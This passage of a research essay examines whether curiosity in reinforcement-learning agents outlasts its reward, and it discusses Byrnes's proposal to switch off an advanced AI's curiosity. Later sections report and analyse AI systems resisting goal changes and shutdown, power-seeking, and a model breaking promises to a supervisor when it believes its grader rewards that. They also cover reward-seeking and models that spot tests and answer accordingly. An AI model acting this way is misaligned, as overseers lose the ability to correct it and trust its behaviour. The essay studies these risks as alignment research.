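*Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (Keller, Kutscher and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest recent evidence. The researchers compared 24 intrinsic rewards. After pretraining, they kept the world model and the recorded data but replaced the actor, the critic and the reward predictor. They describe earlier work, including Plan2Explore, as starting from a pretrained policy, but Plan2Explore's published algorithm also creates a new actor and critic for each task.

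In Craftax Classic, a faster version of Crafter, the best agents had pretrained on the Never Give Up reward. After 500,000 steps on the task, they scored 15.8, compared with 5.9 for agents without pretraining, which would have needed about 3.1 million steps to match them. Most of the final score was therefore due to knowledge and data from an exploring policy that no longer existed. Pretraining itself took five million steps, so it saves experience overall only if several tasks share it.

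The share of pretraining's benefit that depends on the old policy probably differs between tasks. On the robot arm, agents did better without the old policy. In Crafter and on the quadruped, the old policy helped beyond what the world model provided, but it may have contributed a skill, such as walking, rather than a drive to explore. A higher score after pretraining is therefore weak evidence that a drive to explore survived, even when the researchers copied the policy.

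In Craftax, Keller and colleagues also trained some new policies for longer inside the frozen world model before letting them practise the task. Going from 5,000 to 50,000 updates improved the policies' initial performance but made them learn less from later practice, and with 500,000 updates they learned less still. The researchers suggest that such policies become committed to the parts of the game that the model already predicts well. If so, an agent could explore less during a task because of how it trained for that task, regardless of whether its earlier curiosity lasted.

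To separate the exploring policy's effect from the world model's, an experimenter could train four groups of agents, pairing a pretrained or new world model with a pretrained or new actor. All four groups would need new critics and the same amount of imagined training. Once their task scores matched, the experimenter would count their visits to places without reward. If agents with a pretrained actor made more of these visits, whichever world model they had, the old policy would still be affecting their behaviour. If only agents with a pretrained world model made more, the likely cause would be what the model had learned, including its mistakes about where to find reward.

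## Forgetting during fine-tuning, and ways to preserve earlier behaviour

Fine-tuning an exploring policy on a task can change the agent's behaviour even in places it no longer visits. Wołczyk, Cupiał and colleagues examined this effect in *Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem* (2024). Their agents had learned from recorded games or from task rewards, and none had pretrained on intrinsic rewards alone. The experiments therefore show how fine-tuning can erase earlier behaviour, but not whether it erases a tendency to explore.

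### How training in one place changes behaviour in another

An agent that stores its values in a table keeps its old preference in a state for as long as it doesn't revisit that state. A neural network uses the same weights in every state, so an update that improves its behaviour in one state can change its behaviour in another.

Wołczyk and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that walks right along a line to fetch an apple, then left to carry it home. The agent observes a single number o, which is −c on the way out and c on the way back. Its policy has only two weights, w and b:

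P(right) = σ(wo + b)

The function σ converts any number into a probability. The researchers pretrained the agent on the return leg of the trip, then fine-tuned it on the whole trip.

Suppose that both weights start at zero and that pretraining stops when the agent walks left 95 per cent of the time on the way back. If c is 0.1, the observation has little influence and nearly all the learning goes into b, which affects both directions equally. The agent therefore starts fine-tuning by walking left on the way out too. By the time it walks right 95 per cent of the time on the way out, it would also walk right 94 per cent of the time on the way back, even if it has never reached the apple and so never practised the return. If c is 1, the changes to w and b cancel on the way back, so its behaviour there does not change. In the actual experiments, forgetting also got worse with smaller values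 of c and with longer distances to the apple.

An exploratory habit in an unvisited room could therefore survive intact or be replaced by what the agent learns elsewhere, depending on how the network represents the two places. Similar representations do not always cause forgetting. In another test, a robot did two familiar tasks with all its sensor readings shifted by a constant, then did them again with normal readings. It forgot nothing when the shift was 0.01, part of its skill at 0.1, and all of it at 1. With the smallest shift, the old actions still worked, so the robot had little new to learn.

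### Two forms of forgetting

Wołczyk's group divides a task's states into close ones, which the agent meets from the start, and far ones, which it can reach only by getting through the close ones. In a "state coverage gap", pretraining has covered only the far states, and the agent forgets how to act there while it learns to handle the close ones. In an "imperfect cloning gap", the pretrained agent acts reasonably well everywhere, but small errors keep it from reaching the far states often, and its behaviour there deteriorates for lack of practice.

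Agents with reward-free pretraining usually start the task where they started pretraining, so the imperfect cloning gap is the closer parallel. A curious agent may have learned to visit distant rooms during pretraining. If task training then keeps it near the entrance, its behaviour in those rooms can change without any new experience there.

The researchers compared plain fine-tuning with several methods for retaining old behaviour. Elastic weight consolidation penalises changes to the weights that mattered most to the pretrained policy. Behavioural cloning, as they use it here, applies a penalty in a stored set of states:

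penalty = average of KL(π_old(·|s) ‖ π_new(·|s)) over the stored states s

The penalty grows as the new policy's action probabilities move away from the old ones. Kickstarting uses the same formula but averages it over the states the agent currently visits. A fourth method, episodic memory, keeps some of the old experience in the replay buffer.

They used the dungeon game NetHack as their example of an imperfect cloning gap. They started with a network that had learned to imitate a rule-based bot from 115 billion recorded steps. The network scored 5,218 points, although it rarely left the first level. The table gives the results after further training on the game score. The scout score rises as the agent uncovers more of the dungeon.

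| Training on the game score | Game score | Scout score |
|---|---|---|
| Random starting weights | 776 | 371 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 647 | 150 |
| With elastic weight consolidation | 3,976 | 720 |
| With behavioural cloning | 7,610 | 959 |
| With kickstarting | 10,588 | 1,551 |

Plain fine-tuning erased nearly everything the network had learned. The fine-tuned agents also uncovered less than half as much of the dungeon as agents that started from random weights, even though the fine-tuned agents' games lasted slightly longer. This measures exploration after fine-tuning, but the original network explored because it was imitating a competent player.

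Solving the box-pushing puzzles deeper in NetHack's dungeon resembles exploration in that it earns nothing immediately, but it gives access to useful equipment. Plain fine-tuning removed this skill, and the researchers suggest that the agent turned to strategies with quicker rewards. Kickstarting had trouble preserving it because the agent did not reach the puzzles early in training, so the penalty did not apply there. Behavioural cloning, by contrast, used states from the bot's games, which included the puzzles.

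### Robots and Montezuma's Revenge

The researchers tested a state coverage gap with a robot arm that had to hammer in a nail, push an object, pull out a peg and push an object around a wall, in that order. The pretrained agent could always do the last two tasks but had never practised the first two. After plain fine-tuning, it did no better than an agent trained from scratch. With behavioural cloning, it completed all four tasks in 80 per cent of attempts.

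The network had a separate output layer for each task, so the forgetting must have come largely from changes in the shared layers. After 100,000 steps, the agent's success rate at pushing an object around the wall had fallen to zero, yet the network still gave a high probability to some of the correct actions. An agent can therefore stop succeeding at a task before its network has completely lost the behaviour. When the researchers put the two familiar tasks first in the sequence, the agent practised them from the beginning and did not forget them.

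In an experiment on Montezuma's Revenge, an agent was pretrained on the part of the game from Room 7 onwards and then fine-tuned on the whole game. Regular test episodes starting in Room 7 tracked how much it forgot. Its success rate in these tests fell considerably. The rate began to recover after about 20 million steps, by which time the agent was reaching Room 7 again in training, but it never returned to its original level. When fine-tuning included behavioural cloning or elastic weight consolidation, the success rate stayed roughly stable.

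The researchers also recorded how long the agents spent in each room. Agents fine-tuned with and without behavioural cloning both left the unfamiliar first room quickly. Later, those with behavioural cloning visited a wider variety of rooms, while the others spent much of their time in a few, such as Room 9. The researchers conclude that agents can forget how to explore as well as how to complete a task.

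However, these agents received an RND novelty bonus alongside the game score in both phases. Leaving the first room quickly was therefore not persistence, because the bonus still rewarded it. The later difference may also reflect skill rather than a tendency to explore, since an agent that has forgotten how to get past the traps in Room 7 can't visit the rooms beyond it, even if it still tends to explore. To test an agent whose bonus has stopped, an experimenter could use the same method, starting episodes in areas that the agent no longer visits and checking whether it still explores them.

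Reinforcement learning does not always erase earlier behaviour so thoroughly. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, compared it with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on fixed examples. They tested language models and robot models, and found that reinforcement learning preserved much more of the models' earlier abilities at similar performance on the new task. *Retaining by Doing* reports the same pattern in two families of language models.

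Shenfeld and colleagues explain that a model learning from its own attempts tends to settle on a solution close to its original policy. If this also holds for agents with reward-free pretraining, some exploratory habits should survive where they do not interfere with the task. But the comparison with supervised fine-tuning concerns earlier abilities rather than exploratory habits, and a model that forgets less than it would under supervised fine-tuning may still forget a lot.

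### Behaviours that disappear during pretraining

An agent can also lose behaviours while it is still receiving its curiosity bonus. Groth, Wulfmeier and colleagues (2021) trained a simulated robot arm and a simulated humanoid on curiosity alone for 100,000 episodes each in *Is Curiosity All You Need?* The bonus was a prediction error, capped at 1.

The arm had two cubes in front of it. It first pushed them around, then learned to push them up the sloping walls of the bin, which made them easier to pick up. After about 15,000 episodes it favoured the red cube, and by 25,000 it lifted objects reliably. At around 40,000 episodes it carried cubes over long distances but at a lower height. Later it balanced cubes on their edges and corners, and near the end it began to move both cubes at once.

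The humanoid learned to balance within about 2,000 episodes, because an episode ended early if it was about to fall. It then learned to stumble forwards and backwards, stand on one foot and sit down. At about 55,000 episodes it returned to walking, and after 70,000 it balanced again, with new variations. These observations come from single training runs, although the researchers report that varied behaviours emerged consistently.

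Groth and colleagues propose saving the policy at regular intervals and using these snapshots as skills. They tested this by training a new policy to lift the red cube with the help of five frozen snapshots. Snapshots taken between 10,000 and 30,000 episodes sped up learning about as much as a set of hand-designed rewards for reaching and moving the cube. Sustained lifting had developed during this period, so some of the snapshots could already do much of the task.

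The researchers write in their introduction that a policy adapted to a task "might also be biased towards exploration as a side-effect", but that fine-tuning may instead overwrite the earlier behaviour completely. Their experiment tests neither possibility, because they froze the snapshots and started the task policy from random weights.

The arm's history complicates any test of persistence. If an experimenter switches off the curiosity bonus at 30,000 episodes and the arm has stopped lifting cubes by 40,000, the change of reward may not be the cause, since the arm might have stopped anyway. A second copy of the agent should therefore keep training with the bonus for the same number of steps. If a behaviour disappears much sooner in the copy without the bonus, the change of reward probably sped up its loss.

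### An exploring policy as a permanent bias

In *Interesting Object, Curious Agent* (2021), Parisi, Dean and colleagues prevent exploration from disappearing by leaving the exploring policy out of task training. Their method is called Change-Based Exploration Transfer, or C-BET. The pretraining bonus for moving from state s to s′ is

r = 1 / (N(s′) + N(c))

Here N(s′) counts visits to the new state and N(c) counts how often the agent has seen the same change c in its surroundings. Picking up a key is a rarer change than taking a step, so it earns a larger bonus. The program resets the counts at random, about once every 1,000 steps, to keep the bonus from fading.

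During the task, the agent chooses actions with the policy

π_task(s, a) = softmax(f_e(s, a) + f_i(s, a))

The softmax function turns scores into probabilities. The exploring policy's scores f_i stay fixed, while the task policy's scores f_e start from random weights and are trained on the task reward.

If f_i gives opening a nearby door a score of 2 and walking past it a score of 0, an agent with equal task scores for the two actions opens the door 88 per cent of the time. To walk past it 95 per cent of the time, the agent has to learn a task score for walking past that is 4.94 higher than its task score for opening. Where both actions earn the same task reward, training does not consistently favour either one, so the old preference for opening doors remains. The method is designed to preserve this preference, just as Behavior Transfer is designed to preserve earlier behaviour.

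Parisi and colleagues pretrained agents in three small grid worlds with keys, doors, balls and boxes, then gave them tasks in ten environments, seven of them new. In most of these, C-BET agents behaved nearly optimally from the start. Agents pretrained with three other bonuses, including RND, did worse on all but the easiest tasks than agents trained from scratch with both the same bonus and the task reward. In one difficult environment with many rooms, the frozen C-BET policy sometimes reached the goal by itself, but no agent learned the task. The researchers attribute this to the task policy's random starting scores, which interfered with exploration.

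A second test placed pretrained agents in realistic simulated apartments they had not seen before, with no task reward and no further training. C-BET agents visited more than twice as many places as agents pretrained with any of the other bonuses. This is direct evidence that an exploratory policy can keep working in new surroundings without a bonus, but it only covers behaviour just after pretraining, before anything competes with exploration.

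The researchers acknowledge that exploring may conflict with the task, for example when the environment contains dangerous objects that the agent would have been curious about during pretraining. For such cases, they suggest multiplying f_i by a weight that gradually falls to zero. The grid-world tasks do not test this, because each requires the agent to find an object or a distant goal.

The formula suggests that a late decay of f_i could leave the agent less exploratory than one trained without a frozen policy. If the agent has already learned to walk past the door 95 per cent of the time, and f_i then disappears without further learning, the task scores alone make it open the door only 0.7 per cent of the time. An agent that had learned the same 95 per cent without a frozen policy would still open it 5 per cent of the time.

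### Reminding the agent of its past

In *Augmenting Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning with Self-Reference* (2023), Zhao, Zhu and colleagues have the agent look up old experience at every step. One network generates a state to search for. The program then finds the ten most similar states among the last 100,000 and retrieves the short sequence of states that begins with each. Another network condenses these sequences into a list of numbers that the actor and critic receive as extra input.

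An agent with self-reference, unlike URLB's usual actors, has a record of its earlier episodes, though not of the current one, so it could in principle have a drive towards novelty. When fine-tuning starts, all the experience it can retrieve comes from pretraining. Fine-tuning lasts 100,000 steps, so if the program discards the oldest experience first, almost no pretraining experience is left by the end.

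Self-reference raised URLB scores by an average of 5 per cent across ten pretraining methods, but lowered them for DIAYN and another skill-based method. It gave no significant benefit to agents without pretraining.

The study also includes a rare direct measurement of exploration after the switch. The researchers fine-tuned quadrupeds pretrained with RND for 10,000 steps and calculated how much novelty bonus the quadrupeds' behaviour would still have earned. The table gives this as a share of the bonus earned during pretraining.

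| Task | RND | RND with self-reference |
|---|---|---|
| Walk | 46% | 59% |
| Jump | 55% | 66% |
| Run | 59% | 64% |
| Stand | 74% | 68% |

Much of the old behaviour thus remained, even with plain fine-tuning. Self-reference increased the share that remained on three of the tasks but not on standing. Agents trained with plain fine-tuning kept the most old behaviour on standing, perhaps because a quadruped that already stays upright while exploring has little to change.

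These figures do not establish that exploratory behaviour lasts. Zhao and colleagues chose 10,000 steps because the bonus had dropped most sharply by then, and they do not report the bonus at the end of fine-tuning. By the earlier estimate for URLB, almost a quarter of an outdated critic's values could remain at 10,000 steps and still be training the actor to explore. A quadruped that learns to run from scratch will also reach some unusual states, so without measuring the bonus for one, we can't tell how much of the remaining 46 to 74 per cent is due to pretraining. The analysis also used only three random seeds. Repeating the measurement after 100,000 steps, with a group that had no pretraining, would provide much better evidence for fairly little extra effort.

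### Early losses in behavioural foundation models

Behavioural foundation models learn a large family of policies without task rewards. Each policy has its own vector z and is trained to do well on the reward φ(s) · z, where φ(s) is a vector of learned features of the state. Given a new task, the agent finds the z for which φ(s) · z best matches the task reward, then uses the corresponding policy without further training.

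In *Fast Adaptation with Behavioral Foundation Models*, Sikchi, Tirinzoni and colleagues (2025) tried to improve pretrained policies with a few hundred episodes of practice, using four models and 64 tasks. When they updated all the policy's weights, performance dropped sharply at first. On the simulated humanoid tasks, the agents lost their abilities within a few steps and did not recover quickly.

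Freezing the policy network and adjusting only z avoided most of this loss. z has hundreds of numbers, while the network has millions of weights. One version, LoLA, improved steadily in every environment, by about 10 per cent in the simpler ones and 40 per cent with the humanoid after 20 episodes, but it requires a simulator that can restart from any state. The other version, ReLA, also trains a small additional critic, and its performance still dropped at first in one environment.

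These agents lost competence at a task. Three of the four models had learned from data collected by an RND agent, but their policies never received the novelty bonus, so their training gave them no incentive to explore. The experiments are still relevant because they show how soon after the switch damage can occur. If a curious agent stops exploring while its score collapses, the cause may be general disruption rather than the task reward gradually favouring other behaviour. An experimenter would need to record both exploration and score from the first update.

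Sikchi and colleagues attribute the early drop largely to the difficulty of training a critic on new experience that differs from the old. Keeping the pretrained value estimates often reduced the drop. *Do You Really Need to Pretrain Q-Functions for Online RL Fine-Tuning?* (2026), however, reports that agents starting with a pretrained policy did about equally well with a pretrained critic and a new one.

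Adjusting z also leaves the rest of the repertoire intact, because the policy network is frozen. However, the agent explores with that repertoire only if something selects other values of z. *Exploration and Online Transfer with Behavioral Foundation Models* (Bagot, Lefort and Matignon, 2026) does this deliberately when the task reward is unknown at first, by picking policies that should reduce uncertainty about the reward. Exploration during the task comes from this selection rule, not from a habit left over from pretraining.

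### Added machinery as evidence

Many designers evidently expect plain fine-tuning to destroy useful behaviour. *Leveraging Offline Supervision for Efficient and Generalizable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes forgetting as a central failure mode, especially when the task reward is narrow compared with the variety of pretrained behaviour. It cites Video PreTraining, an earlier project in which agents stopped improving and then collapsed when the researchers removed a penalty for departing from the pretrained policy. Ying and colleagues use a penalty during fine-tuning for the same purpose.

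The success of these retention methods is good evidence that plain fine-tuning often loses something that would have raised the task score, but weaker evidence that it loses a tendency to explore. In most of these experiments, the agents lost a skill, such as unplugging a peg, and a retention method can raise the score by preserving skills alone. Researchers also have little reason to develop a retention method when exploration survives without one, so counting these methods exaggerates how often exploration is lost.

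Some designers remove earlier behaviour instead of preserving it. Rajeswar and colleagues discarded the pretrained actor for the robot arm because its exploratory behaviour seemed to get in the way. Both practices make sense if the aim is to keep what helps with the task and remove what hinders it, but neither involves checking what the agent does when its choices don't affect task performance.

Methods for preserving earlier behaviour also make persistence harder to study. A penalty for departing from the old policy acts much like a reward for the old behaviour. If an agent under such a penalty keeps opening drawers, the training objective still favours doing so. To test for persistence, the experimenter would have to remove both the penalty and the novelty bonus, then continue training on the task and check whether the agent still opens drawers.

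## The proposal to switch off an AI's curiosity late in training

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes has suggested that the designers of an advanced AI might give it a curiosity reward early in training and remove it later to make the AI safer. This would work only if the AI's curiosity faded after the reward stopped. Byrnes makes the suggestion in a series of essays on "brain-like" artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI that can learn to do whatever people can. A brain-like AGI would use learning algorithms similar to those Byrnes believes the human brain uses.

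### Byrnes's reasoning

Byrnes divides the brain into a large part that learns from scratch and a small part that steers the learning, partly by sending rewards. In a brain-like AGI, programmers would write the steering part and could include a curiosity reward in it.

In *The technical alignment problem*, which he last revised in January 2026, Byrnes argues that once an AI is capable, designers could turn off its curiosity reward without harming its abilities, and that doing so should eventually improve them. He thinks the AI will probably need this reward at the start, when it knows nothing about the world or itself and cannot work out what would be worth learning. A capable AI can work this out. If it is trying to invent a better solar cell, it will look for new information and surprising results because it has learned from experience that they help.

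An AI's curiosity might need to be turned off because the AI could satisfy it at the expense of things people care about more. In Byrnes's extreme example, an AI is so curious about the digits of π that it wipes out humanity and covers the Earth with computers to calculate more of them. He considers curiosity a smaller problem than the ones in AI safety that nobody has a plan for. But he worries that designers may wait too long to turn it off. They might have to find the right moment by trial and error, and he doesn't have a good answer for how to do this safely with an AI that may be trying to deceive them.

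The same essay gives a reason waiting could be dangerous. An AI with almost any goal has an incentive to stop people from changing that goal, because it is less likely to achieve the goal if it stops wanting to. An AI that had come to value exploring for its own sake might therefore resist losing its curiosity. Designers would have to switch the curiosity off after the AI had learned to explore for practical reasons but before it could interfere with its own training.

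Byrnes uses "drive" to mean a part of the reward function, so removing the curiosity reward removes the drive by definition. But the AI in his model chooses between plans using a value function learned from past rewards. That function could continue to favour exploring after the curiosity reward stops, and the AI would then still have a drive in the sense of a disposition to explore. The plan therefore assumes that the AI needs a curiosity reward early on, that a capable AI explores without one, and that the learned disposition fades when the reward ends.

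### Whether learning has to start with curiosity

Results from some games support Byrnes's view that agents need a curiosity reward early on. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, a novelty bonus was almost essential in Montezuma's Revenge but made no overall difference across Atari games. An agent may therefore need curiosity only where rewards are hard to find, although they probably would be for an AI that has to learn about the whole world from scratch.

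One objection in online discussions is that curiosity solves a problem that animals have and machines may not. An animal has to learn everything in one lifetime, from its own experience. A large fleet of robots can pool what it learns, copy trained networks into new bodies and study many hours of video of people trying things. The fleet could even explore without any curious members if each robot stuck to one guess about how the world works until it succeeded or failed, and the others learned from the result.

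Another reader suggested to Byrnes that designers could start with a trained language model, which already has concepts they could attach goals to. Byrnes replied that he has a similar plan. An AI built this way might never need a curiosity reward, so designers would have none to switch off.

Byrnes also doubts that curiosity would be enough by itself. An AI with no other guidance might spend forever finding patterns in the shapes of clouds and ignore people and technology. He expects that designers would also have to reward it for paying attention to particular things, such as human language. This complicates removing the curiosity later, because the AI could have learned to be curious about people, and designers might want to keep some of that curiosity.

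### Whether a capable AI would explore anyway

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argues that a mind can get the benefits of curiosity without being curious. To learn about the world, an AI probably has to notice when something surprises it and investigate until it can explain it. People do this because they are curious, but an AI could do it because it has worked out that the explanation will be useful. Soares compares this to a robot that has to fetch coffee, which can avoid walking in front of trucks without fearing death, because it can't fetch the coffee if a truck hits it.

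Soares was mainly arguing against the hope that an AI will share human values because it needs to learn. His argument shows that an AI can explore without curiosity, but Byrnes also needs designers to be able to get an AI to that point. One critic of Soares expects powerful AIs to have curiosity drives by default, because rewarding curiosity is an effective way to train them.

Another critic worried that an AI without curiosity would miss changes in its situation, such as a fire hose coming within reach during a fire. A defender of switching off curiosity replied that a chess program does not need a built-in drive to protect its queen, because it can learn from experience that losing the queen is usually bad. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned to play extremely well without such a drive.

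The comparison is good, but whether it holds depends on the training. AlphaZero played huge numbers of games in which losing the queen had consequences. An agent can learn that exploring is worthwhile only if exploring has led to more reward in some of its tasks, and if the agent explored enough to find out. Otherwise it may learn the opposite, as the fine-tuned NetHack agents of Wołczyk and colleagues seem to have done. These agents were far less capable than the AI that Byrnes has in mind, but they show that a task can reward exploration in the long run without producing an agent that explores.

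More varied training might help. *Physics of RL*, an essay with a simple mathematical model, compares two ways of doing a task: a general approach, thinking about how to get reward, and a task-specific skill. Each improves faster the more the agent uses it, and progress in one environment partly carries over to others. If the general approach has some advantage on average and carries over at least as well as the specific skills, adding environments favours it, even if it is very rare at first. In simulations, the number of environments needed grew roughly as a power of its initial rarity.

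According to the essay, much of its reasoning also applies to other ways of thinking that help in enough environments, which could include looking for information before acting. However, the model assumes that getting better at one approach does not help with the other, which the essay calls probably unrealistic. One commenter objected that the model leaves out the effort needed to learn each approach. Another objected that drives tied to a particular context might make the best strategies easier to find.

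Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. Such measurements could help test the essay's prediction about varied training.

If the prediction is right and also holds for exploration, varied tasks would teach the AI to explore for practical reasons, which would help Byrnes's plan. But an AI with leftover curiosity would also do well on those tasks, so the training would reinforce its curiosity too, which would hurt the plan.

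### Whether curiosity fades with its reward

In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Alex Turner argues that reward determines how training changes a network's weights, strengthening whatever computations led to the reward, and that the agent does not automatically come to want the reward itself. On this view, removing a curiosity reward stops the strengthening, but the tendencies already learned last until other updates change them.

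*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes an experiment that suggests when such updates would occur. The reward depended only on the quality of an action, but the researchers gave some actions a trait that was correlated with quality. The trait became more common when the correlation was positive and less common when it was negative, although the program never rewarded the trait itself. The researchers tracked these changes with the Price equation from evolutionary biology. In a simple case where each kind of attempt becomes more common in proportion to its reward, the equation is

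change in the trait's share = Cov(trait, reward) / average reward

where Cov is the covariance, which is positive if attempts with the trait tend to earn more. Suppose that an agent explores in half of its attempts after the curiosity reward has stopped. If it succeeds in 40 per cent of the attempts with exploration and 60 per cent of the others, the covariance is −0.05 and the average reward is 0.5. The share of attempts with exploration therefore falls from 50 to 40 per cent after one round. If both kinds succeed equally often, the share stays at 50 per cent, and if exploring helps, it rises.

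If the curiosity reward were removed, training on the task would thus select against curiosity only where exploring reduces the task reward. In a neural network, curiosity could also disappear where exploring doesn't reduce it, because training in one situation can change behaviour in another, as the forgetting experiments showed.

Curiosity might also become something that the AI values for its own sake. Richard Ngo's *Value systematization* (2023) describes a process in which an agent comes to see its earlier values as examples of a simpler and broader one. For example, an AI that liked looking into drawers, cupboards and boxes might come to value discovery in general. Removing the reward for looking into drawers might then have little effect on the broader value. A comment on the essay argues that an AI's final goals will probably be related to what it was rewarded for in training, and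 will probably include curiosity and gaining resources. These are conjectures about advanced AIs, and the experiments on novelty bonuses do not test them.

### Keys, coins and the wrong goal

Goal misgeneralisation occurs when an agent keeps its abilities in a new situation but uses them for an unintended goal, even if the rewards in training were correct. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco et al., 2022) demonstrated this with an agent in a maze of keys and chests. The agent earned a reward for each chest it opened, and each chest used up a key. In training there were many chests and few keys, so it made sense to collect every key. When tested in mazes with many keys and few chests, the agent continued to collect keys it had no use for, often before opening the chests.

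The agent had never received a reward for picking up a key. If a means to a reward can become something like a goal, an AI rewarded for curiosity itself has at least as much reason to pursue it later. But Langosco's group tested the agent without training it further, while Byrnes's AI would keep learning after the curiosity reward ended. With more training in the new mazes, the agent might have learned to ignore the extra keys, because collecting them takes time. The experiment therefore shows that a learned behaviour can carry over to a changed situation, but not how long it lasts.

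Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár analyse this kind of ambiguity mathematically in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*. They define the training-compatible goal set as all the reward functions for which the trained agent's action was optimal in every state it visited during training. In CoinRun, a platform game they use as an example, the coin was always at the end of the level during training, so the set includes rewards for reaching the coin and for reaching the end. When Langosco's group put the coin somewhere else, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

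Krakovna and Kramár then assume an agent learns a goal at random from this set and faces a new choice between shutting down and continuing. It can reach only states it never saw in training, so the training does not limit the rewards its goal assigns to them. Suppose its goal favours shutting down. The agent would collect the reward for shutdown only once, but it could collect the reward for a certain room repeatedly if it continued. Swapping these two rewards produces a goal that favours continuing and fits the training equally well. With three such rooms, each goal that favours shutdown has three different counterparts that favour continuing, so at least three quarters of the goals with a preference favour continuing. The proof requires that no reward is negative and that the agent gives enough weight to future rewards.

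This result doesn't depend on a curiosity or empowerment reward, which is another reason to compare AIs that had such a reward with AIs that never did. The definition also suggests that after the curiosity reward stops, training on the task rules out only goals that would lead to worse actions in the situations the AI encounters. A goal that combines the task with curiosity about other places could therefore remain in the set.

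Turner criticised the assumption that a trained network has learned a reward function that it tries to maximise. His example was a simulated mouse trained to find cheese in mazes where the cheese was always in the top-right five-by-five block of squares. Most of the reward functions that fit this training would not make the mouse look for cheese in new mazes, or even go to the top right. Turner had predicted that the mouse would tend to do both, because training had strengthened tendencies connected with the corner and the cheese, and it did. He also noted that Langosco's group had found cases in which an agent's actor and critic generalised differently, so an agent may not have one goal that explains everything it does.

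Krakovna agreed that learning a training-compatible goal is a strong assumption, but replied that the theorem is meant to predict only a tendency to seek power, not everything an agent will do in a new situation. She also thought that Turner's "motivations" might count as goals in a broader sense, and that his theory needed clearer definitions. Another participant argued that the network does not have to contain a reward function, as long as it behaves as if it were maximising one.

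The dispute affects what designers who follow Byrnes's proposal should look for after they remove the reward. If Turner is right, they should expect a collection of narrower tendencies, such as opening doors or pulling handles, which may fade at different rates. If an AI instead learns something more like a single goal, its curiosity could appear in situations very unlike those in training, and a test in one familiar room could miss it.

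### Evidence from language models

Researchers have studied what happens when a language model's goal changes, but none of these experiments removed a curiosity reward. In *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025), Arike, Donoway and colleagues had four models from 2024 manage a simulated investment fund. They instructed each model to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in, but to pursue profit first until the fund reached a certain size. The profit phase lasted 2 to 64 simulated quarters, and they then observed the model for ten more.

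They measured drift with two scores, each from 0 to 1. The first compared the model's new investments with those of a copy that had never pursued profit. If the copy put 80 per cent of its budget into low-emission companies and the model put in 60 per cent, the score was 0.2. The second measured how much high-emission stock the model had failed to sell.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0 for new investments in all 240 runs. But after the longest profit phase, when it also received messages encouraging it to favour profit, it scored 0.72 for failing to sell. The other three models drifted more the longer they had pursued profit, and GPT-4o mini already drifted substantially after 16 quarters. In general, the models failed to sell old stock more often than they bought the wrong new stock.

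The researchers then removed the record of earlier quarters from the text the models could see, but left the investments as they were. The drift no longer increased with the length of the profit phase. The models' weights had never changed, so the effect of the old goal came mainly from the record of their own earlier actions. Removing a bonus from a trained agent is different because training has changed its weights, which can't simply be cleared. An AI with a long memory could carry its past in both its weights and its memory, so an experimenter should test it with and without the record of its curious period.

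In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards. A grader is the process that scores a model's answers. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in a training run without safety training, and trained two copies of each on invented documents. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task over honesty, while the other's described a grader that rewards honesty.

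Both copies then had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to finish a coding task. With the late version of o3, the copy that believed its grader was task-focused broke the promise 87 per cent of the time, and the other copy 9 per cent of the time. With an earlier version, the rates were 40 and 24 per cent. Continued reinforcement learning had apparently made the model more sensitive to its beliefs about reward.

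A reward-seeking AI might stop exploring as soon as it learned that exploring no longer earned a reward, before further training changed its weights. The designers in Byrnes's proposal would then see the curiosity disappear, but the AI might start exploring again if it believed the reward had returned. The agents in the novelty experiments could not do this, since nothing suggests that they had beliefs about how the program computed their reward. Højmark and colleagues changed the models' beliefs about a reward but did not withdraw one, so their experiment does not show how long a behaviour lasts after its reward ends.

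The effect may not occur in every model. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (December 2026), vigji tried to reproduce it with Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after its reinforcement learning, but the effect did not appear.

Højmark's group points out that a reward-seeking model and a model that shares its developers' goals behave the same way whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour, so training cannot penalise one without penalising the other. Likewise, a curious AI and one that explores for practical reasons may act the same way as long as exploring helps with the task. If the AI still scores well after the curiosity reward ends, designers can't tell from the score which kind they have.

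### What would count against the proposal

The claim that an AI needs a curiosity reward early in training would be doubtful if agents learned just as much without one. To test this, an experimenter could start two groups of agents with no knowledge in a large environment with many kinds of task, and give only one group the reward. The agents in each group should be able to share their experience, since critics argue that sharing makes curiosity unnecessary. Language models that did well without the reward would be weaker evidence against Byrnes, because they begin by learning from human text and he considers them too different from brain-like AGI.

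An experimenter could test whether a capable agent explores without a curiosity reward by making two copies of an agent that already plans well, removing the reward from one, and continuing to train both on the same tasks. Byrnes expects the copy without the reward to do at least as well eventually. If it fell behind mainly on tasks that require exploration, that would be evidence against his prediction. If it fell equally far behind on tasks that require no exploration, removing the reward may have disrupted its training in some other way.

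Testing whether curiosity fades is harder, because a capable agent often has good reasons to explore. The experimenter would have to offer the agent information that it has every reason to consider useless for its present and future tasks, and that it could get only by giving up a little task reward. An agent that explores only for practical reasons should decline. Curiosity would have outlasted its reward if agents that once had a curiosity reward kept accepting the offer, equally successful agents without that history did not, and the first group lost interest in each thing once it was familiar. Increasing the task reward they had to give up would show how strong their curiosity was, much as lengthening one route would in the test for option-seeking.

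The experimenter could also remove the reward at different times in different agents. If the agents that lost it later gave up more to get useless information, Byrnes would be right to worry about waiting too long. With language models, the experimenter would have to disguise the offer, because Højmark and colleagues found that models sometimes recognised a stated conflict between grader and user as a test and answered accordingly. They had taught the models the grader's preferences by training them on documents, and training a model on documents that describe the information as useless might avoid this problem.
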